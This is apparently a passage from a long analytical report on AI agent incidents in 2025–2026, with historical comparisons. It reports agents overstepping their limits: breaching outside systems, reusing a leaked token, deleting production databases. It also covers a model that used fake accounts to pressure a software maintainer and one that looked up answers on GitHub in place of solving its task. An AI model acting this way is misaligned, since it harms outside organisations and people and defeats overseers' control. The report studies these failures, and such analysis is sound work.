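OpenAI was also slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. If they are right, OpenAI supervised its agent less effectively than someone watching a coding agent on a laptop would.

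The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that specialises in testing for such risks, had a similar accident in July 2026. It was testing how well agents could hack a simulated network, but the agents also had access to the open internet. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use that access, and the institute considers this a possible cause. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used a token that another laboratory's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services.

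Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went further in the same test, submitting malicious code to a real software project and using fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The institute said no harm resulted. The test ran with safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, which is normal when measuring hacking ability but made containment more important.

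Amazon is the only large company in these cases that was not developing or testing a model at the time. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) cites a press report that AI coding tools had contributed to at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business in 2025. In one, an agent reportedly deleted and recreated part of a live system while troubleshooting, and Amazon's cost-analysis service failed for about 13 hours. Amazon is hardly a typical firm either, since it sells cloud services and coding agents.

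### The cases compared

| Incident | Deployer | Access | Supervision | Damage and who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An individual testing a product | Live database | A freeze that didn't remove access | Deleted data, mostly the deployer's loss |
| Amazon, 2025 (reported) | Amazon's cloud business | Part of a live system | Unclear | 13-hour outage for Amazon and its customers |
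| OpenClaw attack, February 2026 | An individual | Means to publish online | Apparently no review of the post | Damage to a volunteer's reputation |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A small company | Token with full powers | Written rules but no approval step | About two days of disruption for the company, rental firms and their customers |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | Open internet | Review weeks later | Breach of a government system |
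| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Internet access gained during a test | Reportedly noticed late | Breach of another company |
| UK test, July 2026 | A government institute | Open internet | Unclear rules on its use | Interference with a real software project, but no lasting harm reported |

The small deployers' agents mostly did damage through access their deployers had given them, knowingly or not, while OpenAI's agents got into systems nobody had given them access to. This difference fits the idea that destroying data takes little skill, while attacking outsiders takes a capable model and an internet connection.

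The table also makes it hard to equate permissive deployers with small ones. OpenAI was among the most permissive deployers on record when it gave an agent without the usual safeguards enough freedom to breach a government portal, and it didn't find out about the breach for weeks.

But it is easier to call a deployer permissive after an accident than before one. PocketOS's written rules would probably have impressed an inspector on 23 April. To learn whether such arrangements cause accidents, someone would have to compare them with those at similar firms that had no accidents, and none of these reports does that.

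### Larger collections of incidents

Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a company that sells data security. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, including incident databases, the security press and complaints in online forums. They sorted the records with Claude and reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

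The 188 cases are useful because they exclude attacks. The most common damage was deletion of data or code, with 65 cases. Halamish and Tokarev say that coding agents running without a confirmation step caused the overwhelming majority of these deletions. In one case, Claude Code reportedly deleted much of a user's hard drive after being left unattended for about 40 minutes. Three other cases each involved a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop.

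These cases support the view that permissive settings matter, but the study doesn't divide its deployers into startups, hobbyists and large firms. Some of its "enterprise" cases look like individual users' complaints. In one, a user reported that Claude Code had moved about 1,446 units of a cryptocurrency between two of the user's own trading accounts without permission. Other cases may not involve an agent's decisions. For example, the study attributes the exposure of 3.7 million customer records from a Sears chatbot to badly configured storage or access controls.

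Halamish and Tokarev's three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases. That adds up to 218, which is 30 more than the 188 cases in the study. Some cases may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. They also write that some data was permanently lost in the PocketOS incident, which both Crane and Railway contradict.

The study found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. If the 27 are part of the 188 and few of the others date from before 2025, the monthly rate rose roughly tenfold. Halamish and Tokarev link the rise to the spread of coding agents and OpenClaw. That is plausible, but interest in such stories also grew over the same period, and a user whose agent deletes a folder is more likely to post about it when similar posts get millions of views.

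Surveys can uncover incidents that companies never made public. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders at large organisations for the security vendor Cequence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 65% said that an agent had acted outside its intended scope, and 29% reported a measurable impact on the organisation. Another 35.6% had caught a near miss before it did material harm.

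If the 29% is a share of all 202 enterprises surveyed, it represents about 59 organisations. Cyera's worldwide search of almost three years of public records found 188 harmful cases, so the survey found nearly a third as many affected organisations as Cyera found incidents. The definitions differ, and a "measurable impact" could be as minor as an afternoon of lost work, but the comparison still suggests that most accidents at large organisations never become public.

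The EMA respondents had adopted AI more widely than typical firms. About 46% said their organisations were already expanding agents across several departments, whereas only about a fifth of American firms report using AI at all. But these were established organisations with security staff and written policies, so we would expect them to be cautious. Although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% gave agents the least access that would do the job. Many may be more permissive than they think, as Crane was.

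Other surveys found similar or higher rates. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the security company Zenity, 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions, and 47% had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey for Token Security, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 65% of organisations had had at least one cybersecurity incident caused by an agent in the past year. According to Kiteworks' *AI Agents*, a vendor's summary of that survey, 61% of the incidents exposed sensitive data.

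All three surveys were paid for by or compiled for companies that sell protection against the problem being measured. The answers may still be accurate, but the sponsors have a reason to prefer broad definitions. "Outside its intended scope" could cover an agent that reads the wrong folder as well as one that deletes a database. The 29% with a measurable impact is therefore more informative than the 65%, though an independent survey that asked about costs and outside victims would be more useful than either figure.

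### Which accidents become public

Which deployers appear responsible depends largely on which collection of incidents one reads. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications, and two from companies in METR's assessment that shared them anonymously. A reader of this list might conclude that incidents happen mainly with the leading laboratories' models under close study. Cyera's list draws on programmers' complaints and could lead the same reader to blame unattended coding tools instead.

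Incident counts depend just as much on definitions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 698 cases of covert, deceptive or unrequested actions between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Chandler in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. That is almost four times Cyera's total for a much longer period, because an unrequested action counts even if it damages nothing.

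Small companies also have different reasons to talk publicly about incidents. Crane published his account while still trying to get his data back, and it reached more than 6.8 million views. The publicity may have helped him get Railway's attention. A bank in his position could call its supplier's management privately, and its lawyers would probably advise it to say nothing in public. Halamish and Tokarev say many organisations are reluctant to disclose leaks and access-control failures, and that some never notice them.

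Smith's interview includes an accident that stayed out of the news. An agent at an unnamed organisation was told to create a sample database for testing. It found a key, copied real production data that included personal information, and put it where anyone on the team could see it. The story comes from a vendor whose product is meant to prevent such accidents, and outsiders cannot check it.

If small companies publicise a larger share of their accidents than large companies do, the record could be heavily distorted. Suppose, for illustration, that small companies publicise one accident in five and large companies one in 100. If the record contained 20 accidents at small companies and 5 at large ones, the actual totals would be 100 and 500. Small companies would account for 80% of the recorded accidents but only a sixth of the actual ones.

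Even those totals wouldn't show which group had the higher accident rate. If the 100 accidents happened among 10,000 agents at small companies and the 500 among 100,000 agents at large ones, the small companies' agents would have accidents twice as often. Nobody knows how many agents are in either group. EMA found that 47% of its respondents had no reliable inventory of even their own agents.

Laboratories may appear so often partly because they keep better records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old logs, while about 46% of EMA's respondents couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. Services Australia apparently didn't know about the breach until OpenAI told it. If the agent had been a hobbyist's, its owner might never have checked, and the agency might never have found out. The lack of recorded cases involving hobbyists is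 therefore weak evidence that their agents don't break into other people's systems.

The laboratories' record is incomplete too. Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had not disclosed an incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

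Public accounts are also a poor guide to causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends giving investigators access to activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. Crane published the command that deleted his database, which is more than most deployers provide. But he and Lemkin presented the agents' written explanations as confessions. A model generates such an explanation when questioned after the event, so it may sound convincing without identifying what went wrong.

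Errors in the record can also persist after someone corrects them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry, lists "significant data loss" although Railway recovered the data. Anyone counting incidents from such summaries could get the number right and still overstate the damage.

### Whether serious harm has begun

The recorded cases show that agents were harming outsiders before most firms had adopted them. This is evidence against the view that slow adoption would delay the first incidents until the median firm used agents. Permissiveness is also a common factor in the best-documented cases, where the agent could do something consequential without a person's approval.

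The record gives much less support to the narrower claim that startups and hobbyists come first. Amazon's reported outages happened in the same year as Replit's deletion, and the most serious intrusions into other organisations' systems came from laboratories. Large enterprises may have had many more accidents than anyone has published. Typical firms are missing from the record partly because many still have no agents.

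None of these incidents clearly meets the OECD paper's standard for a serious incident, so they can be used to date the first recorded harm but not the first serious harm to outsiders. The PocketOS incident might have come closer to that standard if Railway had not kept disaster backups, because the rental firms would have permanently lost three months of bookings. Crane did not know about the backups when he published his account.

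## Whether early incidents make later adopters more careful

Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion reached millions of people, some of whom were presumably about to connect agents to their own databases. If the account led them to check first what their tokens could do, they may have avoided a similar accident. The most hopeful thing about permissive deployers is that they have their accidents early, while most firms can still learn from them.

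For early incidents to make later adopters more careful, somebody has to notice a permissive deployer's failure, somebody has to work out the cause, and the account has to reach other people. Vendors then have to change their products, or cautious firms have to change their rules, before most firms have adopted agents. Colin Shea-Blymyer, the Georgetown researcher, expected something similar from OpenClaw. He told Goldman that people would learn a lot from hobbyists, including why different models behave as they do, before any large company tried OpenClaw.

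We can use the earlier model of permissive and cautious deployers to roughly estimate the value of learning from early incidents. Permissive deployers have had about 48 incidents by the time we expect the first at a cautious firm. If cautious firms learn enough from each one to cut their chance of an incident by 2%, all 48 together cut it by 62%. At full adoption, that saves cautious firms about $3.1 million a month, compared with a total cost of $2.4 million for the 48 incidents. If only one incident in five becomes public, the cut is about 18% and the saving is under $900,000 a month.

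When early incidents make later adopters more careful, that care reduces total harm more than it delays the first serious harm. To delay the first serious harm, the permissive deployers who might otherwise cause it would have to learn from small accidents.

### Product changes, bans and a "Caution" rating

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's data. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases. A change like this can protect even careless customers who have never heard of the incident.

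Organisations also reacted quickly to OpenClaw. By early February 2026, the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had banned it, according to an AI-written OECD entry, *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). A second AI-written OECD entry, *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), adds Meta. In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that several also had to tell their superiors about copies they had already installed. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that some bans covered personal phones on the company's network.

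In April, the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) rated OpenClaw "Caution" in its regular guide to new technology. It reasoned that giving the agent more access makes it more useful but also concentrates dangerous permissions in one place.

These organisations acted while most firms still had few or no agents, as the hopeful account requires. But they were mostly responding to security flaws and to how OpenClaw works, and it is hard to trace any of the bans to one deployer's accident. Some of the bans may also have changed little, since a state-run bank, for example, was never likely to let its tellers run an unsupervised agent on office computers.

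Surveys have the same difficulty. Apono, a company that sells access controls, surveyed 250 senior cybersecurity leaders. *Agentic AI Risk Survey* (Avner, 2026) reports that for 98% of them, security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added scrutiny or reduced the projects' scope. But according to a breakdown in the trade magazine 24x7, only 21% reported significant delays or reduced scope. Another 77% reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny, which could mean as little as one extra review meeting.

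The survey also doesn't show that anyone learned from an accident. Avner says the outage at Amazon's cloud business, which AI tools reportedly caused, did not surprise security chiefs because it confirmed what many already believed. If that is right, security chiefs learned little from the outage.

Some firms were already cautious before the best-known incidents. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) links companies' restrictions on agents to fear of a repeat of the Hugging Face attack in July. But the figures it cites come from a report that Infosys and HfS Research published earlier in the year. Of the 500 enterprises in that report, only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and almost 60% said that even their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks.

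Survey results show one sign that organisations change their behaviour after incidents. VentureBeat asks its readers whether their organisations let agents change live systems after automated checks, without human review. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that, among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or were building towards it fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

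The timing is consistent with early incidents making later adopters more careful. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic disclosed its models' three break-ins on 30 July, and Meta disclosed a similar one on 5 August. However, VentureBeat surveyed a different self-selected group each month, with only 140 people in August, and Plumb says the data do not establish the cause. Spending plans also hardly changed, with about 30% of respondents in August expecting human review to be their fastest-growing investment in agent reliability, compared with 31% in July.

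### How firms learn from other firms' accidents

Firms in older industries have often learned from one another's failures, according to a review by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*. Past accidents on railways, in mines and in aviation reduced later ones, both at the firms involved and across their industries. The effect was strongest after recent, costly or highly publicised accidents. For instance, railways invested more in prevention, such as new track, when a train accident received more press attention.

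People may learn more readily from someone else's failure than from their own. In a study of cardiac surgeons that Dahlin and colleagues describe, other surgeons' failed operations significantly improved a surgeon's later results. Their explanation is that people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck and other people's on what those people did, so they see more to learn from other people's failures. This could help a bank that reads about PocketOS. But the same habit could lead the bank to decide that Crane was careless, that the bank itself is careful, and that it doesn't need to check its own tokens.

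Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, examined whether American banks were more likely to survive after others had got into trouble. Their results suggest that banks gained more from local cases than from distant ones, and more from other banks' near-failures than from outright failures. When the troubled institution was a thrift (a savings institution), it made no difference whether it failed or nearly failed. According to Dahlin and colleagues, banks' near-failures are probably more useful to others because people forget a failed bank after it disappears, while a bank that recovers can explain how it did so.

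PocketOS was a near-failure of this sort. It got its data back, and its founder was still in business to describe what had happened. A startup that closes after its agent leaks customers' records may have nobody left with time to write a careful account. The finding about distance is less encouraging, because a hospital may see little resemblance between itself and PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms.

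The most detailed numbers come from rocket launches. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business' summary, *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they also retained 89% of what they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, about 70% of the lessons from a failure would remain after three years, compared with 4% of those from a success.

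That study measured how well organisations learned from their own experience, so the 89% may be too high for learning from other organisations' incidents. A company that only read about another's database loss has at best a line in a policy document, and no engineers who remember dealing with it.

Some industries have learned much less than railways and airlines. In the United States, the risk of dying in a car accident halved over about 25 years and the risk of train accidents fell by 70%, but deaths from hospital errors showed little or no improvement. Dahlin and colleagues think a weak link between methods and results partly explains such differences. A patient can die after correct treatment or recover after a mistake, so staff get misleading evidence about which methods work.

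In this respect, agents are more like hospitals than railways. An agent with far too much access will finish most of its tasks without harming anyone, so its owner will have little reason to suspect a problem.

### Lessons that nobody hears, or that are too narrow

If an accident stays private, at most the firm that had it can learn from it. Dahlin and colleagues report that many hospital errors go unrecorded, often because staff expect managers to blame a person rather than look for the real cause. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* describes how observers mostly see the organisations that survived, and how business books and the press concentrate on successes. A founder who reads testimonials from people who run whole companies through OpenClaw sees a similarly biased sample.

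Firms that use agents probably have many incidents to hide. In a survey of 1,754 executives and officials in 25 countries by the consultancy EY, 99% of the organisations using agents had had at least one incident or near miss in the past year. International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026) also reports that fewer than half of chief executives said they could shut down an agent immediately. With a rate as high as 99%, some of the events must have been very minor, so the figure is weak evidence of harm. It does suggest that typical firms have plenty of their own incidents to learn from and needn't rely on those of reckless startups.

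Many firms don't change their rules even after their own incidents. IBM, which sells AI consulting, commissioned a survey of 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe and the Gulf. Four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year, but only 40% of those had changed their AI governance policy in response. The others may have fixed the problem through training or software changes, as Nordqvist (2026) rightly points out in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*. Still, a firm that leaves its policy alone after its own incident seems unlikely to change it because of an incident at PocketOS.

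Even a firm that responds to an incident may fix too little. After Lemkin's accident, Replit sensibly separated development and live databases. Nine months later, PocketOS had the same kind of separation, but its agent found a token that worked on the live database. The more general lesson would have been to limit what every credential can do, but that takes more work than separating two databases, and Lemkin's accident did not make the need obvious.

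Blaming an individual can further limit what companies learn from an accident. Dahlin and colleagues cite a re-examination of industrial accidents that attributed 30% to 40% of them to operators' mistakes, down from 70% to 80% in the original investigations. A company that blames an agent accident on a careless user or a misbehaving model may leave the permissions it gives agents unchanged.

Banning one product can also leave the same risk in others. Thoughtworks warns that personal assistants from established vendors carry the same risk it sees in OpenClaw if they need the same broad access to email, files and calendars. Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu launched domestic versions of OpenClaw that run on state-approved models, according to Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster*. These versions keep users' data in China but don't prevent an agent from deleting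 it.

Firms can also agree too closely on what to learn from an accident. Anne Miner, who co-wrote the bank study, argues that an industry becomes more vulnerable when all its members adopt the same supposed best practice. She told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that letting firms try different practices will cause some to fail but may protect the industry as a whole. Companies that all respond to an accident by installing the same automated checker become more vulnerable in the same way.

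### Near misses and the normalisation of deviance

In 2002, the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch and returned safely. NASA investigated only minimally. The next year, Columbia lost foam in the same way, and seven astronauts died. This time, investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. The foam loss on Atlantis had shown much the same danger, but strategy+business notes that NASA had counted that launch as a success.

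A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers judge near misses as successes and then feel safer. With Matthew Cronin, they later found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen then underestimate the danger and take more risk, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015).

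Near misses can still be useful if people recognise them. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they became safer after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. The airlines learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious, The Enterprise reports. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), the near miss had to belong to a recognised category, and people had to know that events in that category had caused accidents before.

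Few agent near misses meet both conditions yet. A case where an agent tried to delete a database but lacked permission probably does, after the Replit and PocketOS incidents. It is also a near miss when an agent reads a stranger's instructions and happens to ignore them, but the agent's owner will probably never know.

Repeated good luck can also change what people consider safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. Engineers had assumed that hot gas would not damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but they found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the seals had enough margin and classed the risk as acceptable. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made it easier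 to accept a little more. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, the seals failed and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

Vaughan concluded that the engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules. They documented the damage and discussed it in the required reviews. But the standard changed in steps so small that each decision looked reasonable beside the one before. This suggests that a conscientious organisation could make the same mistake.

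A careful founder could go through the same steps with an agent. In January he reads every command before approving it. By March he approves them without reading, and in May he turns the prompts off because nothing has gone wrong. In June he gives the agent one more password to save time. He could become a tail deployer this way without deciding to and without seeing himself as one.

The founder's clean record is almost no evidence that his approach is safe. In the model, a permissive deployer like him, who has handed over every password, has a 97.6% chance of two years without an incident. A cautious deployer, such as a bank that checks everything, has a 99.98% chance.

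Experienced Claude Code users rely more on auto-approve, perhaps partly because of this kind of relaxation, though some have presumably learned which tasks are safe to leave unsupervised. Automated tests can also create false confidence. Among the organisations in VentureBeat's August survey that test agents before release, 61% had seen an agent or other AI feature pass its tests and then cause a failure that affected customers, according to Plumb.

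### Pressure to adopt despite the warnings

A company can understand a warning and still decide that it would lose too much by waiting. Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI* describes an IBM survey of 2,000 senior technology leaders, in which 80% said they were under orders to transform their organisations with AI and 77% said adoption was outpacing their ability to govern it. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 leaders involved in AI projects, 74% expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027, but only 21% said they had mature rules and monitoring for them.

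These surveys don't contradict Apono's, since a security chief can slow one project while the chief executive approves five more. But the surveys suggest that many firms will adopt agents before applying the lessons of early accidents, and the hopeful account depends on firms applying those lessons first.

OpenClaw's suppliers also had reasons not to wait. The Register reported that several cloud companies were already offering it as a service when Gartner called its risk unacceptable. In China, Tencent's share price rose nearly 7% on the day it announced three OpenClaw products. Shiv Nadar University links such launches to a national plan for AI to reach 70% of key industries by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The government was encouraging industry to use agents in general while discouraging its own offices from using OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues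 security guidelines* describes the restrictions as a response to a surge in adoption, so the warnings came after many people had installed OpenClaw.

Early incidents can still make firms more careful when competition pushes them to adopt agents, because they can give the agents narrow permissions. Most of the firms in the Infosys and HfS report seem to have done roughly that. Competitive pressure is harder to resist for a startup whose rival has just released a product in half the time, and the most permissive deployments tend to be at startups like that.

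### How bad the early accidents can be

Learning from other people's accidents makes sense only while the accidents are small enough to recover from. If one of the 48 early incidents in the model had cost $500 million, the savings from all 48 lessons would have taken more than 13 years at full adoption to offset it. No amount of savings can offset some harms, such as deaths or the publication of a whole country's medical records.

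Morgan's *Learning From Failed Attempts* passes on Madsen's advice to learn from smaller, less damaging mistakes, but Madsen's research with Desai found that organisations are bad at this. Damaging accidents also had the strongest effect in the studies that Dahlin and colleagues reviewed. People thus seem to learn least from the accidents that do the least harm. A deleted inbox, for example, harms almost nobody, and most people who hear about it will find it funny, so it may do little to make later adopters more careful.

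Early accidents also have to resemble later ones if firms are to learn from them. Firms that hear about deleted databases learn to keep backups out of an agent's reach, which will prevent many future losses. But backups don't help when an agent publishes private records, and no one could have learned from Lemkin's or Crane's accident how to stop an attack that spreads from agent to agent. Some failures can happen only when thousands of firms rely on one model, so a careless startup couldn't suffer a small version first.

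The laboratories' accidents may better preview what later adopters will face, because they involve models stronger than those available to the public. TechTarget notes that in several of the 2026 cases, the model exploited an ordinary mistake, such as an internet connection accidentally left open. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, used such a connection to look up answers on GitHub instead of solving its assigned problem. A company that reads about these cases in August can check its own agents' connections before it gets a model capable of exploiting them.

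Later adopters may have only a few months to learn from early incidents, because open-weight models quickly follow the best closed ones. One of the three Anthropic break-ins went undetected for months, and a delay that long could use up most of that time before outsiders had anything to learn from.

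## Who caused the first serious harms of earlier technologies

Many older technologies have had their first disasters, so we can look up who caused them. Some cases point to the fringe, meaning people other than the main operators or operators who took far less care than their peers, while others point to established companies. We can compare the cases by who caused the harm, how widespread the technology was at the time, who was hurt and what changed afterward.

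### Students, a teenager and a rogue scientist

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, and it did not damage any files. The worm checked each machine for an existing copy of itself. Morris expected administrators to fake a positive answer to keep it out, so he had it install another copy one time in seven even when the answer was positive. It returned to the same machines far more often than he expected, and the extra copies slowed many computers to a halt. A friend sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was too congested to deliver them in time.

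The US General Accounting Office estimated that the Morris worm reached up to 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, and caused between $100,000 and $10 million in damage. Of the historical cases, this is the closest to a permissive deployer's accident with an agent. Morris did not intend any damage, but he let a program act on other people's machines and had no way to stop it.

In February 2000, Michael Calce, a 15-year-old from Montreal, took over university computers and used them to flood Yahoo, Amazon, eBay and CNN with traffic. Yahoo, then a leading search engine, was unreachable for about three hours. A market research firm put the worldwide damage from that week's attacks at $1.2 billion, while the prosecutor at Calce's trial reportedly gave a figure of about $7.5 million.

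The Mirai attacks of 2016 used cameras, video recorders and home routers. Three young Americans wrote a program that searched the internet for these devices and tried about 60 common factory passwords. Researchers later found that Mirai controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak. In September it knocked the site Krebs on Security offline. In October other people used the published code to attack Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic, which made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. Most of the devices' owners probably never noticed. As in a weakest-link problem, Dyn's service depended on the security of devices that belonged to other people, and Dyn couldn't change their passwords.

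The gene-edited babies are a different kind of fringe case. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Most of his field considered this irresponsible, and a Chinese court later found that he had forged ethics documents. He has not reported any illness caused by the editing, so the known harm so far is the lifelong risk he imposed on children who couldn't consent.

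These cases support the fringe explanation less than they seem to, because tail deployers are careless people who mean no harm. Calce and Mirai's creators were attackers. He Jiankui broke the rules on purpose, though he believed he was helping. Only Morris had something like an accident. The Mirai attacks did depend on carelessness, but by ordinary households that had never changed a password and manufacturers that had made this easy to neglect. They were closer to typical users than to a reckless minority.

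### A river captain, a drug company and two trading firms

In June 1816, a boiler burst on the *Washington*, a new steamboat on the Ohio River, and killed several people. Its captain, Henry Shreve, was one of the country's leading steamboat builders. The US Commissioner of Patents later counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats among the industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation stopped them. Congress passed a weak steamboat safety law in 1838 and an effective one only in 1852, 36 years after the *Washington* explosion.

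Thalidomide came from an established drug company, Chemie Grünenthal, which began selling it in West Germany in October 1957 as a safe sedative. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children worldwide whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The first known victim was born on Christmas Day 1956, nine months before the drug went on sale, to the wife of an employee who had brought samples home. Doctors did not publicly link the drug to the malformations until late 1961, almost five years after that birth.

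The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 began, according to the two US market regulators, when a large mutual fund company used an automated program to sell $4.1 billion of stock index futures. The company had set the program to keep pace with trading volume, without regard to price or time. As other automated traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. Share indexes fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before.

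Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it began installing new trading software on its eight servers but missed one. When the software went live on 1 August, that server started running an old function that Knight no longer used. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight received 212 small customer orders and responded by sending millions of its own, losing more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its systems had emailed staff 97 warnings before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The loss fell almost entirely on Knight and its shareholders.

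| Case | Who caused it | How widespread the technology was | Who was hurt | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1816 | A leading captain | A handful of boats on western rivers | People aboard | Boiler tests and licensed engineers, in 1852 |
| Thalidomide, 1956 | A drug company | Not yet on sale | Unborn children | Stricter drug laws, including a US law of 1962 |
| Morris worm, 1988 | A student | About 60,000 computers online | Universities, laboratories and military sites | The first national computer emergency team |
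| Website attacks, 2000 | A teenager | About two in five US households online | Large websites and their users | A White House summit and wider advice to filter forged traffic |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | A mutual fund company, amplified by other traders | Automated traders behind at least half of US share volume | Investors | Pauses in trading of individual shares |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A large broker | Automated trading already standard | Knight and its shareholders | Stricter rules for exchanges' systems, in 2014 |
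| Mirai, 2016 | Students and careless device makers | Billions of connected devices | Websites and their users | Laws against shared default passwords, in California and Britain |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | A scientist who evaded the rules | Common in laboratories, unknown in births | The children | A prison sentence and a new Chinese criminal law |

An established operator can still be an unusual one. Shreve was a leading captain, but hardly anyone owned a steamboat in 1816. Grünenthal was a large company, but its drug harmed a child before any pharmacy had sold it. These cases count against the idea that outsiders always cause the first harm, but they don't support the idea that harm begins only when the median adopter takes up a technology. The two trading cases fit that second idea better, since automated trading was already common. Even there, the Flash Crash was not clearly the first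 serious harm, because an official inquiry had already blamed computerised selling for worsening the stock market crash of October 1987.

Attempts to prevent a repeat usually left the technology in general use. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Defenders responded with better browsers, automated testing, faster updates and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. That societies recovered this way is encouraging, but most of those improvements came years after the Morris worm.

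### Uber's fatal crash

Self-driving cars are the most useful comparison for AI agents because several companies developed similar technology at the same time with different levels of care. Self-driving cars are also Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of careless companies losing out.

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Insurance Journal (2019) calls this the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle. Waymo, now the industry leader, did not open its driverless service to the public until 2020.

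The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s official investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

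The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. It then delayed its response by one second, because Uber had programmed it to do so to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. The last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone.

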